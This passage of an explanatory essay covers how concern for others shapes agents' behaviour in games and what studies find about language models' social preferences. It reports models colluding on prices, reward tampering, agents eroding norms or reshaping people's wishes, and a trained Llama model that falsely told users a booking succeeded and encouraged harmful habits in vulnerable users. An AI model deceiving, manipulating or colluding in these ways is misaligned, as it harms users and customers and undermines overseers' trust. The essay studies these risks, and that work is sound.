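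The harm in this example depends on road C being closed to the altruistic cars. Hill and Brown prove in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) that, in networks of this type, a larger share of altruists never increases the total delay if everyone may use every route. When some combinations of roads are closed, a larger share can increase the delay, and in one of their examples the total rises from 4 to 5 when half the traffic becomes altruistic.

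Managing the cars centrally may not help. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) finds that a centrally managed fleet reaches the same equilibrium as cars that each make altruistic choices on their own, provided that each additional car slows a road at least as much as the one before.

These models treat each car as too small to affect traffic by itself. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) study games with a limited number of players, such as companies sending data over shared lines. If delays are linear and every player gives others' delays the same weight w, total delay in the worst equilibrium can be (5 + 4w)/(2 + w) times the minimum, a ratio that rises from 2.5 when w is 0 to 3 when w is 1. Much like the robots that were reluctant to switch channels, players who care about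 others reject more of the changes that would hurt somebody, so more bad arrangements are stable. More good arrangements become stable too, and the upper limit on total delay in the best equilibrium falls from twice the minimum to the minimum itself.

### Deals that everyone approves

Concern can also lead a group to agree on a bad plan, as with the parents who buy their child a toy worth −8 in total. They make this mistake because they are indifferent to each other. If each gave the other a weight w above 1/9, both would reject the toy, since −9 + 10 − 9w would be negative.

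*A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* lists conditions that rule out such mistakes. If a deal affects only two people and neither cares more about the other than about themselves, any deal they both accept raises the total. A harmful deal that everyone accepts must leave at least two people personally worse off. If at least one affected person gives everyone equal weight, unanimous approval shows that the deal is good. An agent that gives everyone a weight of 1 would therefore be a useful safeguard if the deal needed its consent.

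More concern for others lets pairs of people agree on more good deals, but it also lets larger groups agree on more bad ones. The post's guess is that the overall effect is positive, but the question remains open.

### Threats an altruist won't carry out

Selfish players who meet repeatedly can cooperate by threatening to punish defection. In a strategy called grim trigger, each player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. With the original payoffs, a selfish player gains 2 by defecting once and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation lasts if the discount factor is at least 1/2.

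Concern for others makes defection less tempting, but it also weakens the threat of punishment. Bernheim and Stark point out in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (1988) that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish a betrayal. Alger and Weibull work out how concern for others affects the grim trigger strategy.

| Weight on the other player | Discount factor that sustains cooperation |
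|---|---|
| 0 | At least 1/2 |
| 1/4 | At least 1/3 |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | None |
| 2/3 or more | Any, because no threat is needed |

In the middle range, a player who is supposed to punish a defector would rather cooperate with them.

Alger and Weibull consider only grim trigger, but a different punishment works in this range. After a breach, the offender cooperates while the victim defects. At a weight of 1/2, the offender scores 2.5 by accepting this and 1.5 by resisting, while the victim scores 5 by punishing and 4.5 by forgiving. Both are therefore willing to carry out the punishment, and the threat of it deters defection if the discount factor is at least 0.2. Altruists can thus enforce an agreement with a suitable punishment, though they have to agree on who broke it.

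In Bernheim and Stark's model, two people each own a good that both want, and each decides how much of their own to keep. Each person's payoff is the fourth root of the product of the amount they keep and the amount they receive. Equal sharing gives each of them 0.71. If cooperation breaks down, selfish people keep 99%, the most the model allows, and get 0.32 each. People who place a weight of 1/9 on each other keep only 90% and get 0.55 each. Because a breakdown hurts them less, they need more patience to keep cooperating, and the required discount factor rises from about 0.25 to 0.33. (Alger and Weibull give the increase as 40%, but their formula yields about a third.) The required discount factor rises to about 0.4 as the weight approaches 1. At exactly 1, nobody wants to cheat, so no threat is needed.

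*Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment* (Povey, 2020) describes people drinking beer in adjoining gardens. One by one, they finish and either walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. A thrown bottle lowers the neighbour's payoff by 1, and walking to the bin lowers the drinker's payoff by less, so throwing always reduces their combined payoff. The neighbours can threaten to throw their own bottles into the garden of anyone who litters.

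Altruistic people are less tempted to litter but also less willing to punish. They also mind a punishment less if it benefits someone else. For an agent with a weight of 1/2 on whoever receives the money, a $150 fine is as bad as losing $75. Povey finds that a moderate "Goldilocks" level of altruism works best. At a weight of 0.9, someone whose walk costs 0.95 would still prefer to throw the bottle, while a neighbour whose walk costs 0.2 would strongly prefer not to throw one back.

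### Exploiting an agent that cares

A selfish player who knows that the agent's weight is above 1/4 can defect in every round and collect 5 each time, while the agent keeps cooperating and gets 0. Cooperating is correct by the agent's own objective, because the total is 5 instead of the 2 that mutual defection would bring. But the agent's owner receives the 0 and may not want it to cooperate.

Exploitation can also lower the total payoff. Suppose a rival courier can have his bike serviced for $20. If he doesn't, it breaks down and he loses $60, unless the delivery agent takes over his parcels at a cost of $40 to its owner. An agent that puts a weight w above 2/3 on the courier's payoff helps, since 60w is then more than 40. The courier expects this and skips the service, so the owner spends $40 on a problem that the courier could have prevented for $20. If the agent were selfish, the courier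 would have paid for the service.

The economist James Buchanan named this problem the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull found in 1988 that altruists also take advantage of each other's willingness to help, for example by saving too little for old age. Everyone would be better off if they could commit not to help.

In Gary Becker's "rotten kid theorem", the altruist benefits from moving last, whereas in the Samaritan's dilemma she would benefit from moving first. A selfish child could gain $5 by doing something that costs a parent $10. If the parent afterwards splits the family's income equally, the child's share falls by $2.50, so the child doesn't do it.

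Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, works out when an altruist can get the outcome she likes best by moving first or last. Moving last works only if the selfish person can't change how much she must give up to raise his payoff. The courier can change this, because once his bike breaks down, $40 of the owner's money is worth $60 to him. Moving first works if the selfish person's choice affects only his own payoff at the margin, as the courier's does once the agent has refused to help. An agent could therefore announce that it won't rescue people who skip maintenance, but it has to stick to that policy when a bike breaks down. A side constraint could make it do so, but would also stop it from helping someone who was just unlucky.

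Concern for others also lets people pressure an agent by threatening to harm themselves. The courier might say that he will wreck his own $100 bike unless the agent pays him $50. A selfish agent would ignore him. An agent that believed the threat would pay if the weight w it put on his gains and losses were above 1/3, because −50 + 50w would then be better than −100w.

### Conditional concern

One defence is to make the weight depend on how the other player behaves. Suppose an agent gives its partner a weight of 1 in the first round, and after that a weight of 1 if the partner cooperated in the previous round and 0 if it defected. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a partner that always defects gets 14 and the agent gets 9. With an unconditional weight of 1, the partner would get 50 and the agent nothing. A partner that always cooperates gets 30, so even a selfish partner has a reason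 to cooperate, at least until the last round.

The resulting behaviour is tit for tat, the strategy that won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. If one of two such agents defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on, and their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5. Occasional forgiveness ends the cycle, but a partner can exploit an agent that forgives too often. A patient partner gains 2 by defecting once and loses 3 in the next round if the agent retaliates, so the agent can forgive at most a third of defections.

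The economist Matthew Rabin proposed a different form of reciprocity in 1993. In his model, people give up money to reward those who mean to be kind and to punish those who mean to be unkind. The value they put on this has a fixed limit, however large the payoffs. Two such players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when the stakes are small, but they defect when the stakes are high. With an ordinary weight on the other player's payoff, the size of the stakes doesn't change the choice, because doubling all the payoffs doubles both sides of the comparison.

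Conditional concern suits trading partners and rivals, who can change their behaviour in response. It makes no sense for the sleeping residents, who cannot earn it. It also helps the members of a price cartel keep their agreement, so the agent still needs an unconditional weight on the customers.

### Learning agents with social rewards

Agents that learn by trial and error have to discover that cooperation brings more reward, and researchers have changed their reward functions to make this more likely. In a 2018 study, Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer trained agents on games like the stag hunt. When they made just one agent's reward depend partly on its partner's, the group became more likely to settle on the better outcome. That agent could also do better itself in the long run, but not against a partner that always defects.

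*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) tested rewards based on Fehr and Schmidt's formula in games where the harm from selfish behaviour comes later. In one game, apples grow only if somebody cleans up waste, which earns the cleaner nothing. In another, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Some agents lost reward for having more than others, which resembles guilt, and some for having less, which resembles envy.

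Guilt worked particularly well in the cleaning game. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned up large amounts of waste, and the group collected a lot of reward. The guilt penalty apparently helped because it arrived long before the apples ran out. When the researchers delayed it, the benefit disappeared. Guilt also worked only when enough agents had it.

Envy was more effective at preventing overpicking, and a few envious agents were enough. They punished overpicking as it happened, so the offenders learned what they had done wrong. This complicates the case for leaving envy out of an agent's objective, but the result depends on agents being able to punish each other, which a designer might not want to allow in a deployed system.

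In 2020, Kevin McKee and colleagues gave agents different target ratios between their own reward and everyone else's. Agents trained in groups with mixed targets tended to learn more successful and adaptable behaviour than agents trained in groups that shared a single target. In the traffic models, by contrast, mixing altruists with selfish drivers can be the worst arrangement.

More recently, Richard Willis and colleagues calculated the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while still having a reason to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this share is 60%, because passing on the remaining 40% is equivalent to a weight of 2/3. The 60% figure applies only if both players share. If one passes on 40% and the other keeps everything, the player who shares will defect, because it receives none of the other's payoff. The other will cooperate, because the 40% it receives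 acts like a weight of 0.4, which is enough to make a player cooperate with a defector. In 2025, Willis and colleagues extended the method to more complex simulated worlds and estimated the largest share agents could keep in three of them.

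## Social utility functions in language models

Nobody writes a utility function for a language model, so there is no weight w that a designer can look up or set. Researchers either estimate a model's weights from its choices or train the model on the choices that a particular utility function would produce. Training on willingness to pay is an example of the second approach. The estimates often fit a model's choices well, but they can change when someone rewords the question.

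### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and made them choose one. They asked each question 20 times, with the order of the options reversed in half of them. They then gave each outcome a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that the model prefers x to y with probability

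Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half when the two means are the same. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly predicted 92% of the choices the researchers held back. For random answers, the figure was about 50%. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest rarely preferred A to B and B to C but C to A.

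To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of people from that country. If a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. This is roughly the exchange rate they found for GPT-4o. The model also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. In a weighted sum, an American would have a tenth of the weight of a Japanese person, which no designer had asked for.

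The logarithm itself departs from a weighted sum. Going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000, whereas a weighted sum would count the second change a hundred times as much. People's answers about saving birds from oil ponds were similarly insensitive to the number of birds.

Critics object that an option such as "ten American lives" leaves the rest of the situation open, so two models may fill in the details differently. Mazeika and colleagues accept that each model assumes its own starting point. If a model's starting point already includes a cure for cancer, the model may place little value on news of a cure. The exchange rates also move much closer to 1 when models reason before they answer. The ten-to-one rate therefore describes answers given without reasoning, but it could still matter if a model sorts thousands of applications that way.

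Developers can change these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had language models play the members of a citizens' assembly, using profiles based on US census data, and trained a small Llama model on the assembly's choices. The Llama model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The experiment shows that the method works, but not that real citizens would have chosen the same way.

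### Preferences that don't motivate

A model that puts weight on an outcome should work harder to bring it about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this on seven newer models. Utilities fitted to each model's choices predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. The models then entered writing competitions in which a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others near the bottom. Other models, which were not told what was at stake, judged the writing.

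| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a great effort against none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class writer" against "a skilled writer" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could write better when told to, but the outcomes they preferred did not reliably affect how well they wrote. A reader commenting on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the forum post that presents the study, suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes did affect the writing, even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt.

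Zhou and Ackerman conclude that such preferences are not evidence of motivation. But a model could care about the pandas and still follow a norm of doing equally good work for every client, as a professional translator might. A norm against helping with serious harm would also explain why the model wrote worse when the sponsor planned to fund something like a bioweapon.

Other tests have found some influence on behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how persistently models work on a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models did tasks.

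### Sharing money

Economists can also estimate weights from games with known payoffs. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten openly available models play the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a pot to give the other. Most models offered close to half. Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

Cook and colleagues fitted a version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which penalises having more than others (guilt) and having less (envy). For eight of the nine models they could estimate, the guilt weight was between about 1.5 and 3.7, compared with human averages below 0.5. But any guilt weight above 1/2 makes an equal split the dictator's best choice, because each dollar given away reduces the dictator's lead over the other player by $2. It is therefore hard to tell from the offers how far above 1/2 a model's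 weight is.

The model's role also affected the size of the offer. Llama 4 Scout offered about 45% of the pot when it played the game itself, but recommended offering about 1% when it advised someone else. A delivery agent acts for an owner, so the offers it makes when playing for itself may not reliably predict how it will spend the owner's money.

When Cook and colleagues described the same payoffs as a currency trade, offers moved towards zero. This could mean that the models have no stable concern for others, or that they follow different norms in different settings, since nobody expects a trader to give a stranger half of a position. People, too, tend to be less generous when a situation feels more anonymous. Under either explanation, a designer can't take a weight from one setting and use it in another.

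*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated a guilt weight of about 0.54 for a Gemma model in the ultimatum game, although Gemma 3 gave nothing in the dictator game. The Gemma model's guilt weight was larger than its envy weight, the reverse of the usual human pattern.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in games where both players make choices, a model's behaviour also depends on what it believes about the other player. A model may cooperate because it cares about its partner or because it expects cooperation in return, so researchers also need to ask about its beliefs.

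### Acting as if everyone did the same

In 2013, Alger and Weibull proposed a kind of moral agent that doesn't put a weight on other people's payoffs. They called it *homo moralis*, in contrast to the selfish *homo economicus*. It asks how well it would do if everyone acted as it does, an idea related to Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. If it plays x and expects the other player to play y, its utility is

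(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

where π is its own payoff and κ (kappa) is its moral weight, from 0 to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, its scores are as follows.

| Player's choice | Score if the other cooperates | Score if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3κ |
| Defect | 5 − 4κ | 1 |

Cooperating is better than defecting against a defector if κ is above 1/3, and against a cooperator if κ is above 1/2. Cooperating is therefore never worse than defecting if κ is at least 1/2. A player who instead adds a weighted share of the other's payoff to its own needs a weight of at least 2/3 for the same to hold.

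*Homo moralis* can also solve a problem that concern for others can't. In Regan's example, Whiff and Poof may both fail to push their buttons because each expects the other not to push. If Whiff has a moral weight of κ and expects Poof not to push, pushing scores 10κ and not pushing scores 6, so Whiff pushes if κ is above 0.6.

The formula counts only the agent's own payoff. If every courier took the loud route, the delivery agent's owner would still earn the extra $100, and the residents' lost sleep would not affect the score. To count that loss, the agent would have to imagine that it could equally well have been one of the residents.

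### How GPT-4o played

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 112 people from a 2024 study by van Leeuwen and Alger. The models played three games with several sets of payoffs. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move. In the trust game, the first player can hand over money, which then grows, and the second can return some or keep it all. In this version of the ultimatum game, the first player can offer only an equal split or one fixed unequal split.

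| Choice | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 30% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Cooperates after the other cooperated | 31% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Cooperates after the other defected | 6% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Hands over money in the trust game | 44% | 97% | 0% | 1% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 2% | 1% |
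| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o was far more cooperative than people, while o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models trained to reason at length, were almost perfectly selfish. GPT-4o's choices also hardly changed with the payoffs. Between 18% and 43% of people cooperated as first player, depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o did so at least 94% of the time in every case. It predicted that only about half of other players would do the same.

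Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function that combines *homo moralis* with guilt and envy. GPT-4o's guilt weight was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people, and its moral weight was 0.05, compared with 0.10. Guilt alone can explain much of its behaviour. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and ends up 5 ahead, so at a guilt weight of 0.61 defecting has a utility of 5 − 0.61 × 5 = 1.95, compared with 3 for cooperating.

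Even this pattern depended on the prompt. GPT-4o cooperated with a defector 2% of the time when Lu and colleagues reworded the instructions for language models, but 95% of the time when it received the same instructions as the human players. When told to be purely self-interested, it still returned every act of cooperation.

### Training on 400 games

Lu and colleagues then trained two versions of GPT-4o, one to be self-interested and one to be a *homo moralis* with a κ of 1/2. Each version learned from 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. For each game, a program worked out the best strategy for that type of agent, assuming that other players cooperated as often as people do. Each training example contained the strategy and the reasoning behind it. In most of the games, other types of agent, such as altruists, would have chosen differently.

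In one example, both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. The first player expects the second to cooperate 28% of the time if the first cooperates and 11% of the time if the first defects. For the first player, cooperating is worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 on average, and defecting is worth 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72. A self-interested agent should cooperate if it goes first and defect if it goes second.

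| Choice | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other cooperated | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after the other defected | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Hands over money in the trust game | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Offers an equal split | 96% | 100% | 100% |
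| Accepts an unequal split | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The self-interested version learned to defect as second player, but it didn't always play selfishly. In one game, its stated beliefs implied an average payoff of 27.5 from cooperating first and about 50 from defecting, yet it cooperated every time. Lu and colleagues suggest that it had seen too many examples in which cooperating first was correct. It also did two things a selfish player would never do: it returned money in more than half of the trust games, and it rejected an offer of 15 in the ultimatum game even though this left it with only 10.

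The fitted weights mostly moved in the right direction. The moral version's κ rose from 0.05 to 0.41, close to the target of 0.5, but its guilt weight was still 0.44 when it should have been zero. The self-interested version's guilt weight fell to 0.22, but its κ rose to 0.17 when it should also have been zero.

### Self-driving cars

To see whether the training affected other decisions, Lu and colleagues used questions about self-driving cars from a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues. A car can either stay on course and kill a group of pedestrians or swerve and kill its passengers. All three versions of GPT-4o always chose swerving to save ten pedestrians as the moral option, compared with about three quarters of people. Lu and colleagues then had the models rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to buy a car that swerves and one that stays on course, if they were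 riding with either a family member or a coworker.

| Kind of car and other passenger | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, family member | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Saves the most lives, coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Protects passengers, family member | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Protects passengers, coworker | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

The buyer is a passenger in every case, so a selfish buyer should want the car that protects its passengers. The self-interested version's answers showed almost no interest in that car and strong interest in one that would sacrifice the buyer and a coworker. Lu and colleagues nonetheless take the change in its answers about family members as a sign that its training carried over. The moral version's answers were more consistent, but GPT-4o had given nearly the same ones before this training.

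### Price collusion

The last test concerned two firms that repeatedly set prices for similar products. Each unit cost 1 to make, and firm 1 sold

100e^(8 − 4p₁)/(e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

units at a price of p₁ when its rival charged p₂. If each firm maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93, which would raise their combined profit from 44.6 to 67.5. One prompt emphasised protecting long-run profit, which encourages collusion, and the other encouraged exploring and mentioned that undercutting the rival increases sales.

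| Pair of sellers | Average price, collusive prompt | Average price, competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two self-interested versions | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral versions | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Under the collusive prompt, GPT-4o set prices about 80% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, while the moral versions went only 37% of the way. GPT-4o, the most cooperative model in the prisoner's dilemma, was therefore the worst for customers, much as the refinery agents that shared profits paid nothing for their permits. When a moral version competed with a self-interested one, the moral version tended to keep the same price, which helped the self-interested version keep its price high. Each pairing had only two or three runs of 300 rounds under each prompt.

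The moral version's low prices are good for customers, but the *homo moralis* formula implies higher ones. A seller that considers what would happen if both firms charged its price will find the monopoly price best. With a κ of 1/2 and the demand above, two such sellers would settle at about 1.71 in a single round. The formula leaves out customers' welfare, so the moral versions' price of 1.44 probably reflected a broader idea of what a moral seller does.

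GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o4-mini from April 2025, so neither shows how current models behave. In Andon Labs' more recent vending-machine games, Claude Opus 5 took part in price cartels, but Opus 5.5 decided against colluding. Even a recent estimate may therefore not apply to a developer's next model.

### Holding an objective or imitating it

A model could play like *homo moralis* because it works out what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or because it has learned what moral agents usually do in games like these. The difference matters when the usual answer is wrong.

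One of the prisoner's dilemmas is a good test. Both players get 45 if they cooperate and 15 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 10, an average of 50. An agent that is equally likely to move first or second therefore does better if everyone follows a rule that leaves exactly one player defecting. With a κ of 1/2, the best strategy is to defect as first player, defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. Lu and colleagues found that a moral version of the model, given no description of its identity, chose this strategy every time. A general habit of being nice is unlikely to explain this, because the strategy looks like the opposite of morality. The moral version that was given a description of its identity gave mixed answers.

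The calculation apparently carried over to new payoffs in the game the model had trained on, but much less reliably to cars and prices. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu see broader transfer in safety tests, where the moral version's score for resisting attempts to elicit harmful answers rose from 0.22 to 0.84. That is a large improvement for 400 games, but resisting such attempts has little to do with *homo moralis*, so the training may have made the model more careful in general without giving it the intended objective.

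A model's explanations don't settle the matter either. When Cook and colleagues had Phi 4, a Microsoft model, play the dictator game, it justified offering 40% by saying that people commonly accept such offers. But a rejection in that game would have left Phi 4 with the whole pot, so it seems to have repeated what economists say about the ultimatum game.

Looking inside the models gives more direct evidence. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a large model's choices from its internal activity, which shows that the activity contains the relevant information but not that the model uses it. Cook and colleagues changed the activity. They measured the difference between a model's internal state when a prompt called it "rationally optimizing" and when the prompt called it "fair and equitable", then used that difference to push the model towards either behaviour. They had measured the difference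 on currency trades, but applying it also changed offers in the ordinary dictator game. Some representation of fairness therefore affects choices in both settings, although this doesn't show that fairness has the same weight in every setting.

A designer may only need the model to make the right choices wherever people use it. Chen, Hansen and Lu propose certifying a model for a particular use by testing it on new situations of that kind, and testing it again whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. A delivery agent's tests would then have to include loud routes and sleeping residents, since good results in the prisoner's dilemma are weak evidence of how a model will treat bystanders who have no move to make.

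## How an agent can distort the signals it is scored on

Even an agent with exactly the objective its designer wanted cannot directly observe how much people lose. It has to infer their losses from prices, complaints and answers to questions, all of which it can influence. If influencing these signals is easier than reducing the losses, a capable agent can raise its score without helping anyone.

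*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how an agent may collect more reward by breaking conditions that the designer of its reward function assumed would hold. In a simple gridworld, one such condition is that the agent stays off the square that stores its reward settings. The designer can fence off that square, but market prices are harder to protect because an agent that trades with people is part of the market that sets them.

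### A price with no market behind it

A participant in an online discussion proposed a safer version of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Its goal would be to make paperclips that cost one cent in the human economy. Killing everyone would destroy the economy, so the machine would supposedly have to keep people alive and trading. A critic asked how the machine would know what a paperclip costs. If it uses the price of the last sale and nobody is left to trade, the price stays at one cent forever. Destroying the market would even help the machine, because a glut of paperclips could no longer push the price down.

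The proposer suggested requiring an active market, but the machine could then create programs that sell paperclips to each other for one cent. The proposer next argued that an intelligent machine should realise that nobody could have meant to ask for total control of its reward. Perhaps it would, but knowing what people meant does not give a machine a reason to act accordingly.

An agent that maximises the market value of its property could exploit a similar loophole. It could print many vouchers, each for a barrel of oil, keep only enough oil to honour one of them, and count every voucher at the full price of a barrel.

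The delivery agent could unintentionally eliminate a price difference it relies on. Suppose it infers the value of quiet from the extra $150 a month that tenants pay on quiet streets. If it starts delivering at night on every street, no quiet flats will remain to compare with the noisy ones. If it then treats the missing rent difference as zero, it will conclude that noise harms nobody.

### When prices respond to the agent

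A buyer can treat prices as given only if it buys too little to change them. Suppose an agent wants to buy water from a village well that supplies five barrels a day, which the villagers value at $40, $20, $10, $5 and $2. Each barrel is worth $12 to the agent's owner. Everyone pays the same price, just high enough to outbid the villagers who go without.

| Barrels the agent buys | Price per barrel | Owner's profit | Value of all five barrels to their users |
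|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $10 | $87 |
| 2 | $5 | $14 | $94 |
| 3 | $10 | $6 | $96 |

An agent that took the price of $2 as given would expect to pay $6 for three barrels, but they would cost $30. A profit-maximising agent that understands its effect on the price stops at two, although the third is worth more to the agent's owner than to the villager who gets it instead. This keeps the price at $5, so anyone who relies on it will underestimate what another barrel is worth. An agent that gave everyone a weight of 1 would buy three, but it would need to know the villagers' valuations as well as the price to work this out.

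*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a measure of how much a firm can change people's behaviour. A firm's power is the largest change, averaged across everyone, that any one of its possible actions would cause. If the most a video platform could do is make half its users watch two more hours a week, its power is one hour a week. A firm with little power can do no better than learn from the data it has, much as a small seller accepts the market price. A powerful firm can also steer people towards behaviour that is more profitable or easier to predict.

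In one model, a monopoly that can treat each user differently has the most power to change users' behavior, while competition between just two firms with interchangeable services can reduce that power to zero. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023) illustrates this with a traffic service. If millions of drivers follow the service's predictions, they change the traffic it predicts. A new competitor would weaken this effect.

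### Wearing down a norm

Suppose the delivery agent measures the norm term N by the share of residents who still object to night deliveries. At first they all object, and the penalty is $250. After each noisy night, a tenth of the remaining objectors give up, so the penalty falls by 10%. The agent gives the residents' valuations a weight of zero in this example, to isolate the effect of the norm.

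The first noisy delivery scores 100 − 250 = −150, so an agent that considers one night at a time never makes it. But if the agent makes noise every night, the penalty falls below $100 after nine nights, and the total score becomes positive on the 23rd. After a year, the total is about 34,000, compared with zero for the quiet route. An agent that plans a year ahead will therefore break the norm until nobody expects it to comply. Some residents may have stopped minding and others may have decided that complaining was useless, but the number of objectors is the same in both cases.

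An agent can also change a norm by controlling what people see. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes how AI systems can strengthen some norms through rewards, weaken others through automated moderation, and create new expectations about how people communicate. An agent that ran the neighbourhood's message board could hide complaints about noise. It might not have to persuade most residents, because a small committed minority can sometimes change a convention.

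Trying to change norms is not always wrong. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when changes in the law sometimes changed informal norms about social distancing. But voters can hold a government to account for doing this, while the delivery agent would be weakening a rule that exists to restrain it.

### Changing what people want

Now suppose the agent gives the residents a weight of 1 and, before taking the loud route, can spend $30 on either earplugs for them or advertisements that make sleeping badly seem admirable. Either way, each resident would then pay only $1 to avoid the noise. Both plans score 100 − 30 − 30 = 40, so the agent is indifferent between them, even though only the earplugs help people sleep.

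*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for what a system does when it gradually shapes its users' wishes to suit its own ends while appearing to serve them. Some economists use "laundered" in almost the opposite sense, for the well-informed preferences they recommend.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at +100. A system that scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment breaks even with the second theory and comes out ahead from the third. The paper proves, for a simple class of models, that a system with this objective will change people's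 preferences if the change raises the average reward and the system plans far enough ahead. Short-term planning does not solve the problem, because some manipulation raises the reward at once. Clickbait, for example, gets attention immediately and loses the user's trust later.

Language models can learn to manipulate people during training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

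In another setting, the model acted as a therapist, and some users approved when it encouraged harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged only them. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training did little, and using another AI to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers designed the vulnerable users, so the experiment does not show how common the problem would be with real users.

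*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined a preference model, which developers use to help train assistants by predicting which answers people will prefer. The model sometimes rated answers that could undermine a person's independence above alternatives that would not, but it did not strongly favour them.

Even people's decision to keep using an assistant can be a misleading signal. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, people use an assistant less when it misjudges their values, but flattery can hide the error. At the default settings, a gap of 0.5 between a person's values and the assistant's estimate of them reduces the chance of use to 29%. If flattery makes the error seem 90% smaller, the chance is 88%.

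### Shopping agents that make the same mistakes

Prices can stop reflecting what people want even if no agent tries to manipulate them. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider agents that shop on people's behalf. Nobody can describe their own preferences completely, so the agents will sometimes buy the wrong things, which hurts their owners and can distort prices for everyone else. Hadfield and Koh explain that prices remain accurate if each consumer has little effect on them and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

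Suppose 10,000 agents independently misjudge a product's value by $1, each equally likely to be too high or too low. The average of their estimates will typically be off by about one cent. If they all run on the same model and it overvalues the product by $1, the average will be off by $1, however many agents there are.

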